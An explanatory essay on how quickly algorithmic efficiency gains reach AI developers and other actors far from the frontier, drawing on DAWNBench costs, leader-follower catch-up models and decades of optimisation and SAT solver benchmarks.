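# How Fast Algorithmic Efficiency Gains Reach Actors Far from the Frontier

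## What it means for an efficiency gain to spread

A better algorithm, or step-by-step method for solving a problem, lets the same computer do more or a cheaper one do as much. In fields as different as commercial planning software and image recognition, such improvements have cut costs at least as fast as better chips have. The organisations with the largest machines and the most specialised staff are well placed to benefit first. How long the same improvements take to reach a university group, a small company or a lone programmer matters for several current policies, including export controls on AI chips. So does whether the gap to the leaders is any smaller once the improvements arrive.

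Image recognition has unusually good records. A common test uses ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. To pass, a program's five best guesses must include the right label for 93% of the pictures in a held-out set. DAWNBench, an open competition run by Stanford University's DAWN research project, measured the time and cost of training a program to this standard. The project's own starting entry, from October 2017, cost $1,112.64 in rented computers. By 2021 the cheapest run cost $4.59, according to the AI Index's yearly survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*. By these figures the cost fell about 240-fold in four years, though the report gives the drop as 223-fold.

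The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) credited the fall in training cost to both algorithm design and cheaper cloud computing, without giving shares. DAWNBench's dated entries allow a rough split. The starting entry ran for ten days on eight of Nvidia's K80 chips. By January 2018 another team had moved to eight newer V100 chips, which cost five times as much per hour but finished almost seventeen times sooner, for a total of $358. Later entries include runs on eight V100s that cost $72.40 in April 2018 and $7.43 in March 2020. Between January 2018 and March 2020, training time fell 41-fold, from over fourteen hours to under 22 minutes, and slightly cheaper rental accounts for the rest of the saving. The last step, to $4.59, comes from a later competition, MLPerf, whose entrants all train the same network, so new algorithms probably explain little of it. Altogether,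 better software accounts for a factor of about forty, and cheaper hardware and rental for about six at most. The six is an upper limit because the team that changed chips in January 2018 also switched to a smaller network.

Better software doesn't always mean a better algorithm, because a program can finish sooner either by doing less arithmetic or by keeping the chip busier. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the arithmetic needed to reach almost the same target fell about tenfold in four years, while the dollar cost on DAWNBench, measured from the most expensive starting entry, fell 184-fold in about one year. The dollar figure also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. Coleman, Kang and colleagues, in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*,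 calculated that some of the best entries still underused the chips' specialised circuits by up to ten times.

The cost of matching an older language model has also fallen. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). This 600-fold drop reflects newer chips as well as better methods and data.

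A falling price for a fixed result lets more people reach it, which *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the access effect. The same efficiency gains also raise what every budget buys, including the leaders' budgets, which the paper calls the performance effect. So none of these prices shows that anyone caught up with the leaders.

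### The basic terms

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a program, or the hardware that performs them. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation). *Algorithmic efficiency* is measured by how much compute an algorithm needs to reach a fixed result, and it improves as that amount falls. The *frontier* is the best result anyone has reached by a given date.

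The *halving time* is the time better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for a fixed result. With a halving time of *h* months, that compute falls by a factor of 2^(*t*/*h*) in *t* months. Estimates differ a good deal even for one task. Hernandez and Brown's tenfold fall corresponds to a halving time of 17 months, whereas Pilz and colleagues cite nine months for the 93% target between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, the slower rate gives a sevenfold saving and the faster one a fortyfold saving. The two estimates cover different years and different sets of models, and a prediction of when a follower can afford a result will vary with the halving time used.

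*Effective compute* is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained over a stated older algorithm. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and that image-recognition algorithms became 25 times more efficient over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. The factor of 25 is a *compute-equivalent gain*, because matching the 2018 method with the 2012 one would have taken 25 times the compute. Hernandez and Brown call the calculation speculative because it applies a gain from one task to much larger systems built for other tasks.

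### Near and distant followers

A *near follower* has very roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute and a skilled team, and is typically a well-funded rival laboratory. A *distant follower* has a hundredth or less, as most university groups, small companies and individuals do. A clear case of a gain reaching modest hardware came in August 2019, when one DAWNBench entrant, Chuan Li, reached the 93% target for $19 on four rented GTX 1080 Ti cards, which Nvidia sold for gaming.

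Findings about near followers may not hold for distant ones, partly because some gains grow with scale. The research group Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times that size. A follower with a thirtieth of the budget therefore got about a quarter of the gain from the same idea. Both runs were tiny by current standards, so the figures do not apply directly to a real laboratory, but they are enough to rule out assuming that one efficiency figure holds for everyone.

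Actors also differ in how they can get access to an efficiency gain. A rival laboratory can hire an engineer away from the leader, which a university department can seldom do. But actors with less compute do not always get the gain later. A student can download a released model on the day of release, while a rival company that insists on training its own may need months.

### What spreads, and by which routes

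*Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* (Cottier, 2022) defines diffusion as the moment when an actor acquires an existing product of AI research, such as an algorithm, code, a dataset or a trained model. It helps to distinguish knowledge of a method, the ability to use it, and the finished product, because an actor can have one without the others.

The main technique in the April 2018 entry, from the teaching and research group fast.ai and a team of students, was to train on small images at first and enlarge them as training went on. The idea is easy to understand, but using it takes code, suitable chips and some skill. Every ImageNet entry came with a link to its code. When Coleman and colleagues reran the best ones, though, those that enlarged images did not reach the target every time. The published price covers only the final run, not the failed attempts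 or the engineers' time. Someone who only wants to sort photographs needs none of this, since a trained classifier is free to download. Buyers of optimisation solvers, programs that search for the cheapest schedule or route under given constraints, get a licence and may never learn how the program works.

Running a trained model can also require a lot of hardware. Cottier calculated that the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, take up about 350 gigabytes, while the best machine-learning chip on the market in 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory.

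Gains travel by at least seven routes:

- Researchers publish, and others read: fast.ai took its image trick from papers on different tasks, as Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, recounts.
- Programmers release code, and a user may then gain merely by installing an update; Google trained the same network on the same hardware 1.4 times faster after moving to the next version of TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software.
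- Staff change jobs and take what they know with them.
- Rivals rediscover a method independently, which is common in science: in a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics that Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, describes, 63% said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once.
- A follower copies from a product's outputs by training its own model on them, which practitioners call *distillation*; DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute, by Epoch AI's account.
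- A developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, and so creates an *open-weight model* that anyone can download and run.
- Somebody steals the method or the weights; Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

Readers of a paper gain knowledge but must find their own hardware, whereas users of released weights get a finished model but learn little about how to make the next one. A follower who depends on released weights can therefore nearly catch up on the day of a release, then fall steadily behind until the next.

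### Three measures of a gap

When people say that a gap is closing, they may mean the *lag*, the time from when a leader first reaches a result to when a follower does. They may instead mean the ratio between the two sides' effective compute, or the difference in their test scores. These measures don't always move together, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that a leader's effective compute doubles every six months and a follower has a quarter as much. Two doublings separate them, so the follower trails by twelve months. Some years later the leader's effective compute doubles every three months and the follower has only an eighth as much. Now three doublings separate them, but each takes three months, and the follower trails by nine. The lag has shrunk by a quarter while the ratio has doubled. Scores add a further complication, because an easy test runs out of room at the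 top:

| Measure (invented figures) | Earlier date | Later date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's effective compute as a multiple of the follower's | 4 | 8 | grows |
| Lag | 12 months | 9 months | shrinks |
| Scores on an easy test, leader and follower | 60 and 40 | 96 and 90 | shrinks |
| Scores on a hard test, leader and follower | 5 and 2 | 50 and 15 | grows |

Even on a single test, equal gains in score can represent very unequal gains in quality. Hernandez and Brown give the example of a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy, which is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%. The first removes all but one in five hundred of the errors, while the second removes fewer than half.

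The right measure depends on the use. A government that wants time to prepare defences against a dangerous capability needs to know the lag, counted from the day the leader first had that capability. In a direct contest between two sides' systems, the ratio of compute may matter more. A customer choosing between two products cares about scores, and perhaps only about whether both are good enough for the job.

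### What three fields can show

Solvers allow the cleanest measurement of algorithms, because one can run a twenty-year-old release and a current one on the same computer and the same problems. But their makers sell a finished product, so solver data are much more useful for studying who can buy a gain than how knowledge of it spreads. Code-breaking results are unambiguous, since a key is either broken or not. Public record attempts are dated, and governments have declassified some of what they knew and when. But new records usually combine better methods with more hardware, and the sample excludes what governments still keep secret. Machine learning offers the most evidence on followers who are actively trying to catch up, and it bears most directly on AI policy. Its evidence is also the messiest of the three, because algorithms, data and chips all change at once, companies withhold their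 costs, and a test that separates leader from follower one year may fail to do so the next.

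## What simple models predict about leaders and followers

If costs fall for everyone at a known rate, one can calculate when a small budget will buy what a large one buys today, and how much more the large budget will buy by then. These calculations rest on strong assumptions, so they are mostly useful for seeing how the answer changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

### One curve, two effects

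Pilz and colleagues describe AI training as two conversions. Money buys arithmetic operations, and operations produce performance, which here means something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a test set. If *i* is the sum spent, *H* turns dollars into operations and *A* turns operations into performance, then

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

Better chips improve *H* and better algorithms improve *A*. Either way, next year's curve of performance against spending lies above this year's.

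The performance effect is the increase in the accuracy that a fixed sum buys. The access effect follows from it, because if that sum buys more accuracy next year, a smaller sum must then buy this year's accuracy.

Pilz and colleagues describe how three kinds of actor reach "Capability X", an ability that appears once performance passes a threshold. Large investors try to push the frontier, secondary actors spend seriously on AI without trying to lead, and academics or individuals have very little to spend. At the start nobody has the capability. The large investor gains it after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor after a second, and an individual can afford it after a third. By then the large investor has had two further rounds of gains and is well past the threshold. In this example, budgets stay constant, everyone gets each improvement at once, and nobody can use an AI model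 that someone else trained.

Followers do catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and hardly anyone benefits from further progress. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice control that needs to recognise only a fixed set of commands and is no more useful if it understands rare words. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, the performance effect no longer helps it, while the access effect continues to bring others up to the same level.

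Diminishing returns have the same effect more gradually. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a study of large language models (LLMs), found that developers improve most in the skills where their previous model was weak. It found no evidence that a stronger rival predicted a stronger new model. Diminishing returns would explain this, but the cause can't be identified from the data, and a score that was low partly through bad luck would also tend to rise at the next release.

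Pilz and colleagues give several reasons why leaders may nevertheless stay ahead. Spending on compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Companies have also become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Google, for example, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it inconvenient to switch to an equally good rival. In algorithmic trading, where one firm's gain is another's loss, a tiny advantage in speed may be enough to win most of the profit.

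### How long a fixed budget takes to catch up

The three-actor story gives an order of arrival but no dates. To get dates, let *R* be the leader's present compute divided by the follower's, and let *g* be the factor by which better hardware and algorithms multiply what a fixed budget buys each year. After *T* years the follower's budget buys *g*^*T* times as much as now. It matches the leader's present level when *g*^*T* = *R*, so

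*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a yearly factor of 1.4 for hardware and 2.8 for algorithms (a halving time of eight months), which multiply to *g* = 3.92. At that rate, a near follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs ln 10 / ln 3.92, or about 1.7 years, to reach the leader's current level. Each further factor of ten adds another 1.7 years, so a distant follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs about 3.4 years.

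Most of the speed comes from algorithms. The distant follower would need 4.5 years with better algorithms alone and almost 14 with better hardware alone.

The follower reaches the leader's present level after 3.4 years. If the leader's budget also stays constant, the leader will still be a hundred times ahead then, because the same efficiency gains will have multiplied both sides' effective compute. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that leaders' spending on compute has grown 3.57-fold a year. At that rate, the leader's advantage would grow from 100-fold to about 7,300-fold over the same period.

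The lag grows as well. A leader that gains 3.92-fold a year from efficiency and 3.57-fold from spending multiplies its effective compute by 14 a year. It therefore passed the distant follower's present level only 1.7 years ago, but the follower will need 3.4 years to reach the leader's present level. A follower on a fixed budget takes a year to make the progress that the leader makes in about six months, so the lag grows by nearly half a year every year.

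The formula also treats *g* as something that arrives from outside, whatever the leader does. If followers learn much of what they know from the leader, that can't be right, and the difference matters most when the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of pauses in AI development, gives the follower two sources of progress. Its own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the capability gap each month, and learning from the leader closes a fixed fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains. After the leader halts, a gap of size *G* shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month. Learning is fast at first and fades as less remains to be learned. Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the follower draws level after

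*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀ / *a*

Here *u* is how much the follower learns from the leader relative to what it finds out for itself, at the time of the halt. If *u* is large, the follower takes much longer to catch up than its lag suggests. For a follower six months behind to need twelve months to catch up, about four-fifths of its progress must come from the leader. Gan took both the six and the twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the four-fifths is inferred from guesses, not measured.

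Compute matters a lot in this model too. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. A leader that slows down can't be overtaken as long as it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. Its lead may still shrink, because the gap settles where the follower's learning from the leader offsets the difference in their research speeds.

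### Why the gap in loss grows and then shrinks

By both measures used so far, compute and time, a follower with a fixed budget falls further behind a leader that keeps spending more. Gundlach and colleagues looked at what the extra compute achieves and reached a more hopeful conclusion for followers. They measured *loss*, which shows how badly a language model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative logarithm of the probability. The model's loss is the average of these values over a long text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero.

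Loss falls with training compute *C* along a power law, which Gundlach and colleagues write as

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, because no model can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, so each increase reduces the loss by less than the one before.

Now take two developers who both start with a $1,000 training run, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. The "meek" one spends $1,000 for ever and gains only from better hardware and algorithms. The other also multiplies its spending by *s* = 3.57 a year. If *k* is the loss above the floor at the start, and *α* is the exponent 0.155, the gap after *t* years is

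gap = *k* × [*g*^(−*αt*) − (*gs*)^(−*αt*)]

At the start the two terms are equal. The leader's term then falls faster and a gap opens. Soon the leader has little left to remove, while the follower still has plenty, and from then on the follower's loss falls faster than the leader's. The gap peaks when both fall at the same speed, which happens when *s*^(*αt*) = ln(*gs*) / ln *g*. Solving for *t* gives

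*t* = ln[ln(*gs*) / ln *g*] / (*α* ln *s*)

With these parameters the peak comes after 3.3 years. The formulas give the following course, for loss above the floor:

| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

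Gundlach and colleagues put the starting year for a $1,000 budget at 2017, when a run at that price was state of the art. For a budget like GPT-2's, the peak would fall in the early to mid-2020s.

The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, from 2020, the formula puts the peak at about nine years, while Gundlach and colleagues report about ten. They found that their broad conclusion holds when the other parameters change. For instance, the gap hardly changes if the leader's spending stops growing after five years, because extra compute adds so little by then.

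It is harder to say whether a gap of 0.09 is small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which model predicts better, if the judge could see the probability each model gives to every token (a word or piece of a word). For a 5% chance of error, the judge would need about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 30, or a sentence or two, after ten years. A human reader would need much more text, but the difference has not disappeared.

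Their own check against real models gave mixed results. Among models sold at a similar price per token, the best score on a hard test of general knowledge quickly converged with the overall leader's. Lower running costs help narrow this gap. By their estimate, a tenfold cut lets a user run a network ten times larger, which would correspond to a hundred times the training compute. Among open-weight models grouped by size, a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

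### Two engineers, two answers

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), the same three researchers and two colleagues narrowed the claim by asking which performance metrics behave as loss does. They call a metric *meek* if the gap between two developers shrinks to zero in the long run, even though the leader's effective compute grows by a larger factor each year. Any other metric is *mighty*, provided performance never falls as compute grows.

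Every metric with an upper bound is meek. Performance that always rises with compute but can't pass a bound must approach some limit. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both approach the same limit, and the gap in their performance shrinks toward zero.

For metrics without a bound, the gap between leader and follower depends on how quickly performance grows with compute, *C*. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor *b* a year and the follower's by a smaller factor *a*. If performance equals log *C*, the gap after *t* years is *t* × log(*b*/*a*), which grows forever. If performance equals log log *C*, the gap approaches a constant, log(log *b* / log *a*), because the ratio between the two developers' values of log *C* approaches log *b* / log *a*. With growth factors of 14 and 3.92, that constant is about 0.66.

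The two developers end up a fixed distance apart in log log *C*, so the gap between them in any metric is roughly that distance times the metric's slope with respect to log log *C*. The gap closes only if that slope falls to zero. For metrics whose slope eventually moves steadily in one direction, this is the same as growing more slowly than log log *C*. Very few metrics grow that slowly. To raise log log *C* by one, a training run of 10^20 FLOP would have to grow to about 10^54 FLOP.

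Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals, say every hour, and wants each hour's work to be correct. The other wants the agent to handle the longest possible task with a tolerable chance of success. The success rate on one-hour tasks is a meek metric because it can't exceed 100%, while task length has no limit.

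Their paper includes a stylised calculation, with its code, that starts both developers level in March 2023. It assumes that the leader's *time horizon*, the length of task in skilled human time that an AI completes half the time, doubles every seven months. The follower moves along the same path at 0.55 times the speed. Running their constants forward gives:

| Years from start | One-hour tasks, leader and follower | Time horizon, leader and follower |
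|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 83% and 49% | 6 hours and 1 hour |
| 10 | nearly 100% and 97% | 14,000 hours and 67 hours |

After ten years, the engineer who checks every hour has little reason to pay for the leader's agent, while the one with long projects has more reason than ever. They differ only in what they want from the same two agents.

The two metrics diverge because small errors compound over long tasks. If each step of a task fails with probability *ε*, an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/*ε* steps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate on a single step only from 99% to 99.9%, but it increases the length of that task from 69 steps to 690. Under the loss law, halving the error takes roughly ninety times the compute.

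Similarly, any cheap smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, so a larger computer adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people, though it may still help against another engine.

### Equal access, fixed data and gains at every scale

All of these results are based on the assumption that efficiency gains reach everyone equally. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated that shared improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period they studied. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If the leader's private methods accounted for that entire difference, a distant follower's disadvantage would grow from 100-fold to 6,100-fold and its catch-up time from 3.4 to 6.4 years. This is an extreme case, because 61 is the largest difference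 found and the developer with the best methods may not have the most compute.

Slower sharing also delays followers. If they received algorithmic gains of 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the 3.4 years would become 5.3. Fogelson and colleagues point out that private methods only delay convergence on a bounded metric, as long as some shared progress continues. For anyone planning over five years, that delay may matter more than eventual convergence.

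The loss law also holds only if both developers train on the same kind of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. At this scale, much of what counts as algorithmic progress in the formulas is better data, which a follower gets only if somebody publishes it.

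Developers now do a good deal of training after the model has learned to predict text, chiefly by reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for this later stage, because the developer can keep choosing new things for the model to learn. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all the progress between them to later training. So a follower could match a leader's loss and still be years behind.

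The loss data don't follow a smooth curve either. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a held-out sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Under the law of Gundlach and colleagues, steady growth rates in compute, algorithms and data give smaller falls each year, so a sevenfold acceleration means that either growth in at least one of them sped up or the measurement is misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and the test sample is small. OpenAI plotted loss against date, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would help to show what changed.

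Finally, the formulas give everyone the same percentage gain from a new algorithm, but some gains grow with scale, as the comparison of the transformer with the LSTM showed. Fogelson and colleagues argue that such gains act like faster growth in the leader's spending, so leader and follower still eventually converge on a bounded metric, but the follower falls further behind first. If the leader's extra growth were tenfold a year instead of 3.57-fold, the loss gap would peak a little sooner, after 2.8 years, but at 0.30 instead of 0.20. Patel and Han suspect that some kinds of work favor small models and others favor large ones. Careful data filtering may help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, whereas much of the research on model design has made very large training runs possible.

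## Optimisation solvers: old and new programs on the same machines, and who has the fast ones

Simple models of leaders and followers assume a yearly gain from better algorithms. For optimisation solvers, researchers can measure that gain by re-running old releases, and public benchmarks show how much slower free solvers are than commercial ones.

### What a solver does

A *linear program* is the problem of choosing values for some variables to make a weighted sum as large or as small as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. For example, a refinery might choose how much of each crude oil to buy to maximise profit within its capacity. The permitted choices form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is normally a best choice. The *simplex method* moves from corner to corner along the edges until no neighbouring corner is better. *Barrier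 methods* go through the interior instead.

In a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), some of the variables must be whole numbers, since a haulier can't send 2.4 lorries. The usual method first ignores that rule and solves the linear program. If the answer is 2.4 lorries, it splits the problem into one part that allows at most two lorries and another that requires at least three, then treats each part the same way. It drops any part that can't beat the best whole-number solution found so far. Each part is called a *node*, and a hard problem can produce millions of them.

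*Boolean satisfiability* (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Chip makers use SAT programs to look for faults in a design. Since around 2000, the leading programs have mostly worked by guessing values, following the consequences and, after a contradiction, adding a condition that rules out the combination of values that caused it.

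A *solver* is a general program for one of these kinds of problem. The user describes the problem in a standard form, and the solver looks for an answer and proves that it is right, or that no better one exists.

### Twenty years of progress on one machine

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new commercial solvers on an eight-core desktop computer. The old ones were versions of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from 2000 to 2003, and the new ones dated from 2017 to 2020 and included Gurobi, which was released after 2003. For each problem the researchers kept only the fastest old time and the fastest new time, because no solver is fastest on every problem. In earlier tests the three main commercial solvers had been about equally fast on average, but on a single problem the fastest could be a thousand times as fast as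 the slowest. One of the four researchers works for FICO, which sells Xpress.

To isolate the effect of hardware, one test used the same old version of CPLEX on a Pentium III and on the modern machine. The modern machine solved 33 linear programs 21 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 16 to 47 times. In a second test, on network problems, it was 20 times faster.

The software comparison used 60 linear programs, mostly from public benchmarks, and 339 mixed-integer problems from three editions of MIPLIB, a public library of test problems. It excluded problems solved too quickly to time properly and mixed-integer problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours. Both the old and new solvers solved 56 of the linear programs and 105 of the mixed-integer problems within a day. On those problems, better software made solving about nine times faster for linear programs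 and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. Including hardware improvements, the speedups were about 180 and 1,000 times.

Speed-ups on individual problems vary widely around the averages. In nine examples that combine both kinds of progress, they ranged from 33 times to almost 44,000 times. The largest gains came where the new solver needed far fewer nodes, and on one problem the count fell from 28,354 to one.

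Some choices in the test favoured the new solvers. Their makers had tuned them on MIPLIB problems, and the researchers used default settings, which may suit the old solvers less well than careful tuning would have. However, the averages leave out the most important change. Of the 240 problems in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day on the modern computer, while the new solvers needed 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues declined to quote a speed-up for these problems. Assuming that the old solvers finished exactly at the time limit would give a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit, so the factor depends mostly on the limit chosen.

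A bigger computer would not have helped the old solvers much either. Raising the time limit from two hours to 24, which is twelve times the compute, let them solve only 14 more problems. Most of the 149 therefore have no useful compute-equivalent gain, because no affordable amount of hardware would have replaced the new software. By contrast, given enough time, the old solvers can finish almost any linear program that fits in memory.

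### From factors to yearly rates

The most famous speed-up figure in the field comes from Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi. He reported that one production-planning model, a linear program, ran 43,500 times faster with 2003 software than with 1988 software on the same machine, roughly the difference between a month and a minute. But this was a single large model, and large models gained most. An earlier study by Bixby, which Koch and colleagues summarise, found an average speed-up of 2.3 times between 1997 and 2001 over 677 linear programs, and more than 20 times for those with over 500,000 rows.

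*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, quotes a 780,000-fold speed-up for mixed-integer problems between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware improvements. This figure multiplies the gains from one release to the next. Direct comparisons of distant releases give far smaller speed-ups. The table converts the main results into yearly rates and halving times, taking the interval in Koch and colleagues' study as twenty years.

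| Comparison | Period | Factor | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 104% | 1.0 years |
| Linear, 56 problems | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% | 6.3 years |
| Mixed-integer, cumulative | 1991–2015 | 780,000 | 76% | 1.2 years |
| Mixed-integer, CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 1991–2007 | 68 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Mixed-integer, CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% | 1.4 years |
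| Mixed-integer, CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% | 4.5 years |
| Mixed-integer, 105 problems | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Hardware, single core | 2001–2020 | 20 | 16% | 4.6 years |

Comparing CPLEX 1.2 directly with 11.0 understates the gain, because the old version solved only 15% of a similar test set within the time limit, and runs that hit the limit are counted as taking only that long. The cumulative figure avoids this problem but comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Bixby also produced a 21-year series for linear programming. Hernandez and Brown note that he ran Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains, but they judge the estimate conservative because time limits made the older solvers look faster than they were. Mixed-integer solvers improved by somewhere between 17% and 76% a year, which is about as precise as the evidence allows, and the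 more recent direct comparisons are near the bottom of that range. Koch and colleagues also see diminishing returns, with each new idea helping a smaller share of problems.

### The same test for SAT

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, set up a contest between new software on old hardware and old software on new hardware. They gathered old computers from friends and colleagues and settled on a Pentium III from 1999, the oldest that could run a modern operating system with enough memory. Their modern machine dated from 2019. Each solver had fifteen minutes for each of 200 problems. The averages over three old and three new solvers were:

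| Problems solved, of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer beat old software on the new one by 94 to 80. The two sides tie at 124 if we take the best result on each problem from any of the three solvers.

The table also shows that twenty years of better software let the 1999 computer solve 41 more problems and the 2019 computer 111 more. MapleSat, which won the 2019 race, solved 195 problems on the newer machine but only 77 on the older one, where the slightly older solver Glucose solved more. Fichte and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware is part of the reason. Problem counts are not speed-ups, so the result doesn't show that the gain itself grows with compute, but much of the gain was unavailable without a newer machine.

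For their "SAT Museum" (2023), Armin Biere and colleagues repaired solvers from the previous three decades so that they would compile again, then ran them on the same modern hardware. The solvers improved steadily across the whole period.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. On a logarithmic scale, Koch and colleagues' results put the software gain at 73% of the hardware gain for linear programs and 131% for mixed-integer ones. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, collected the published worst-case step counts for 113 families of algorithms. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 30% to 43% had improved at least as much as hardware for problems of moderate size. These step counts measure theoretical progress,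 which can differ greatly from progress in practice. Koch and colleagues note little theoretical progress on linear programming in the two decades in which the software became nine times faster.

### How far the free solvers trail

Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has published solver comparisons since the 1990s. His slides *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019, updated March 2026) give results for the 240 MIPLIB problems, with a two-hour limit for each. The table scales average times so that COPT, a commercial Chinese solver, is 1 in both tests. HiGHS, SCIP and CBC are free.

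| Solver | Time, 2023 | Solved, 2023 | Time, 2025–26 | Solved, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 0.65 | 227 | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| COPT | 1 | 212 | 1 | 219 |
| HiGHS | 5.7 | 159 | 7.4 | 162 |
| SCIP | 7.1 | 137 | 9.9 | 136 |
| CBC | 10.6 | 107 | not in this test | not in this test |

In 2023, HiGHS was 8.8 times slower than Gurobi, the fastest solver, while SCIP was 10.9 times slower and CBC 16.3 times. If the fastest mixed-integer software halves its solving time every 3.5 years, HiGHS was about eleven years behind and CBC about fourteen. These lags are rough estimates because the rate comes from the period before 2020, and because unsolved problems usually enter such averages at the time limit, which makes weak solvers look better than they are. As a cross-check, the commercial solvers of 2000 to 2003 could solve no more than 91 of the same 240 problems, even with a whole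 day for each, so the free solvers are well past the frontier of twenty years earlier.

The two tests show no sign of the free solvers catching up with COPT. The gap appeared to widen, but the widening may not be real, because the machines differed and Mittelmann had shuffled the rows and columns of each problem for the later test.

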